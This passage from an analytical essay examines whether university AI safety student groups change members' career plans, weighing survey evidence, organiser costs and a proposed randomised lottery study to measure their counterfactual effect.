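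Even this small rise might not reflect a change of mind. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match a participant's first rating with their last, and six fewer people answered at the end. If the 16 who answered at the end were all among the original 22, and the six who were missing had given an average rating of about 2.7 at the start, the other 16 would already have averaged 3.69. The whole increase would then come from less interested people leaving. That seems quite likely, since the least interested people usually drop out first. A number or nickname on each form would have made it possible to match the ratings without revealing who anyone was.

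One or two students could also have changed their plans completely without it showing in the averages, and that might be enough to justify the course. But Josh, who was also a facilitator, didn't notice people changing their plans in the discussions either. He had expected students who had given little thought to their careers to change direction often once they heard strong arguments, and was confused when they didn't.

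Josh attributed the Vancouver result mostly to circumstances. Paid jobs in the field seemed out of reach, the city had no large AI safety organisation, and the group had no famous alumni. Some students had to worry about family expectations or money. Josh also thought that people may need months or years to absorb the arguments, so a survey in the last week of a course may come too early. Most of these conditions apply equally in Groningen or Saarbrücken, so groups there should probably expect results closer to Vancouver's than to Harvard's.

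### Do plans turn into work?

Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. Around 50 people took part in the group's programmes in its first year, and the original goal was to have at least four working in the field within two years. They guess that the group contributed to some of these decisions, but they can't say how many of the seven would have entered the field without it.

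Georgia Tech's group has done better. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, reports that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in one academic year, which it calls an "outlier year". It advises other groups to look for promising people on their course and invest heavily in them. This may well work, but it makes the group's own contribution harder to judge, because organisers who are good at spotting talent will choose people who might have succeeded anyway.

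In continental Europe, the most visible careers are those of founders. Jan Wehner of the Delft group now works on AI security, and Manon Kempermann went from the Saarland group to SAIGE. Founders are the least likely to have needed persuading, since they cared enough to start a group, but they may still have gained a great deal from running one. For some of the Vancouver team, organising was their first contact with the wider field. Nobody has published figures on what became of the 162 people who had finished courses in the Netherlands by late 2023.

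One obstacle is time. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a first project can save about a year for University of Chicago students who arrive with no research experience, but they still need three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research. Kairos's estimate of five to nine months was for its most promising participants, so both estimates could be right.

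A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the LessWrong copy of Bergal's essay, thought three years might be too long, and guessed that about half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Others replied that newcomers can use the same systems to learn faster, and that much of the useful work is in policy and communication. The objection is therefore much more serious for a first-year student who wants to do technical research than for a law student about to graduate.

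The shortage of jobs is another obstacle for applicants, but employers also struggle to find qualified people. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that a vacancy can attract hundreds of applicants while only a few have what the employer wants. One AI policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but the institute behind it heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to run the fellowship. A group therefore does more to relieve the shortage of qualified people by helping one student become a good researcher or manager than by producing another 20 keen beginners, who mostly add to the competition for jobs.

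Some students will also use what they have learned to make AI more capable. Commenters on Bergal's essay argued about how much this matters. One imagined 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, then added 500 to each. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so safety seems to gain even if half the recruits work on capabilities. But the 500 extra capabilities researchers will still matter to someone who thinks the danger comes from how fast AI advances.

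A commenter from the research programme MATS reported that eight of its alumni work on safety for every one who works on capabilities. But MATS selects people who have already decided to do safety research. A student group admits many who haven't, so it can't assume the same ratio among its alumni.

### What the 2023 survey shows

In an appeal for students to found new groups, Chin and Rodskog write that a 2023 survey found university groups were "the single most common career influence" on people working on catastrophic risks.

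Bergal's essay gives the original results of her team's survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. University groups came first, named by 82 people (25%). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was named by 66, effective altruism conferences by 38, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, by 37.

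The ranking is accurate, but three quarters of respondents named no university group among their top four. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it put all university groups in one category but counted different writers' books and essays separately. Bergal calls the categories "somewhat subjectively decided". She also warns that her team found some respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field, and that respondents may have thought first of programmes her employer funded because her employer was running the survey.

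The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Delft's group started around the end of that period, and Amsterdam's came later. Many of the university groups respondents had in mind were probably EA groups. Only five people named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, but the course was so new that few could have taken it and found work by 2023.

Bergal also collected stories from people whose work she considers important. The friends and contacts they made often mattered more than a syllabus. Adam Kaufman joined the reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there and met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at one of the group's retreats. He now works at Redwood and thinks he probably wouldn't have got the job without talking to Shlegeris in a hot tub. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, remembered older students at Harvard repeatedly pushing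 him to apply for things. Bergal says she hand-picked these examples.

A survey of people already in a field cannot show how much a group helped them get there. For example, 100 students might join a group while 100 others, equally interested in AI safety, have no group to join. If 20 from each hundred eventually work in the field, the group made no difference. But in a survey of those 40 people, half would have belonged to a group, and many of them would sincerely name it as a major influence.

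To measure the group's effect, a researcher also needs data on the 160 people who did something else. Some of them may have lost interest because the group's course was dull or an organiser was overbearing. 80,000 Hours believes this is rare but admits that such people are hard to survey.

### What it costs

AIS Collab Germany estimates that each completion took 9 to 10 hours of organisational work, calculated as volunteer hours divided by the number of people who finished. This implies a total of about 270 to 300 hours for the winter round, which had 30 completions, and about 340 to 380 hours for the summer round, which had 38.

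The winter total looks low if it includes everyone's time. The 16 moderators working two hours a week for eight weeks would have used 256 hours, leaving almost nothing for processing 118 applications. Either the moderators prepared very little or the estimate leaves out some of their work. It certainly leaves out the participants' time. They reported preparing for 135 minutes a week, which comes to about 18 hours for each person who stayed for eight weeks.

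A student in Christchurch, New Zealand, spent about 150 hours on an eight-week course that about nine people attended each week, according to *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew*. That is about 17 hours per regular attendee, including the extra work of doing everything for the first time. At Harvard and MIT, more than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week for about three months. Their total was at least 1,500 hours, or 25 for each of the 60 people still attending, but this also covered two retreats and the opening of an office. The German programme took little organiser time per attendee by comparison, as one would expect when several groups share the administration.

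The courses are meant to lead to careers in AI safety, however. The summer round took about 23 to 25 hours of work per planned career if a quarter of all 60 participants had such plans, and 170 to 190 hours if only the two who said so did. The summer survey put the share of people who would not have engaged otherwise at a quarter. If the same share of plans were due to the course, each extra plan took around 700 hours on the higher estimate, or about four months of full-time work. This would still be very worthwhile if every plan led to a career. If one in ten did, each career would take about four years of work, and a talented organiser might do as much good by going straight into research. The case for the groups depends heavily on how many plans lead to careers, which nobody has measured.

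Supporters usually argue that recruiting others multiplies a person's impact. Bergal reasons that someone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has almost doubled their own lifetime impact, and that persuading a friend takes far less than a lifetime. The reasoning is sound if the friend is as talented and would otherwise have done something much less useful. One reader asked why a person with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. The objection is weaker for students, who have less experience to give up, but medicine still loses a potential doctor when a medical student switches.

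80,000 Hours applies the multiplier to BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of these 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the result would be about ten careers, and the true number might also be much higher than 100.

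### How to measure the counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a group is the difference between what students do after joining and what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe both, the best substitute is a comparison group that differs only by chance. In its first term, the Vancouver group had 58 applications for 32 places. Its organisers could have chosen among the suitable applicants at random and followed up with all of them two years later, including those not chosen.

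Applicants who didn't get a place could still take BlueDot's online course or read on their own. This wouldn't spoil the comparison, because they would do the same if the group didn't exist. But the organisers couldn't offer them a place the following term, because the comparison would then end after a few months.

The main outcome should be verifiable, such as a job, doctorate or full-time fellowship in AI safety two years after the draw. The organisers should decide what counts before they see any results. They should also look for outcomes on public profiles and lists of fellows, because a survey that only 13% of people answer would undo the benefit of the lottery.

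The number of students needed depends on how large an effect one hopes to detect. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the approximate number in each half is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share who would enter the field without the course and p₂ the share who would with it. If the course raised this from 10% to 20%, each half would need 196 people, or about 400 altogether. An increase from 5% to 10% would require about 860.

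People who don't turn up make the effect harder to detect. The researcher has to compare everyone offered a place with everyone who wasn't, because those who attend are keener than those who don't. If only half of those offered a place came, as in the German winter round, an effect of ten percentage points on attendees would shrink to five across everyone offered a place. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people with an offer and 680 without. A simple remedy would be to hold the draw at the end of an introductory evening, so that only people who had shown up once could enter.

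No single group is large enough for such a study, but about 20 groups could run one together if each had 20 applicants for ten places. Drawing lots separately in each city would keep differences between cities from distorting the result. ENAIS, which had 2,361 applicants over 11 rounds, could have run several such studies. But the German organisers accepted 82 of their 83 applicants in summer 2024, and it is hard to turn away interested students when there is room for them. Organisers would first have to advertise more widely to attract more applicants than places.

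A lottery for course places would also leave much of a group's effect unmeasured. Students who lost could still come to talks, make friends at the drinks afterwards and hear about fellowships from someone who got in, which would reduce the measured effect of the course. To measure the effect of a whole group, a funder could choose at random which universities to help first. Chin and Rodskog's list of 36 American universities would suit this. They could look for founders at 18 of them this year and at the other 18 later, then compare how many students from each half apply to research programmes. With 36 universities, the comparison could detect only a large effect, and students at some of the waiting universities might start groups without help.
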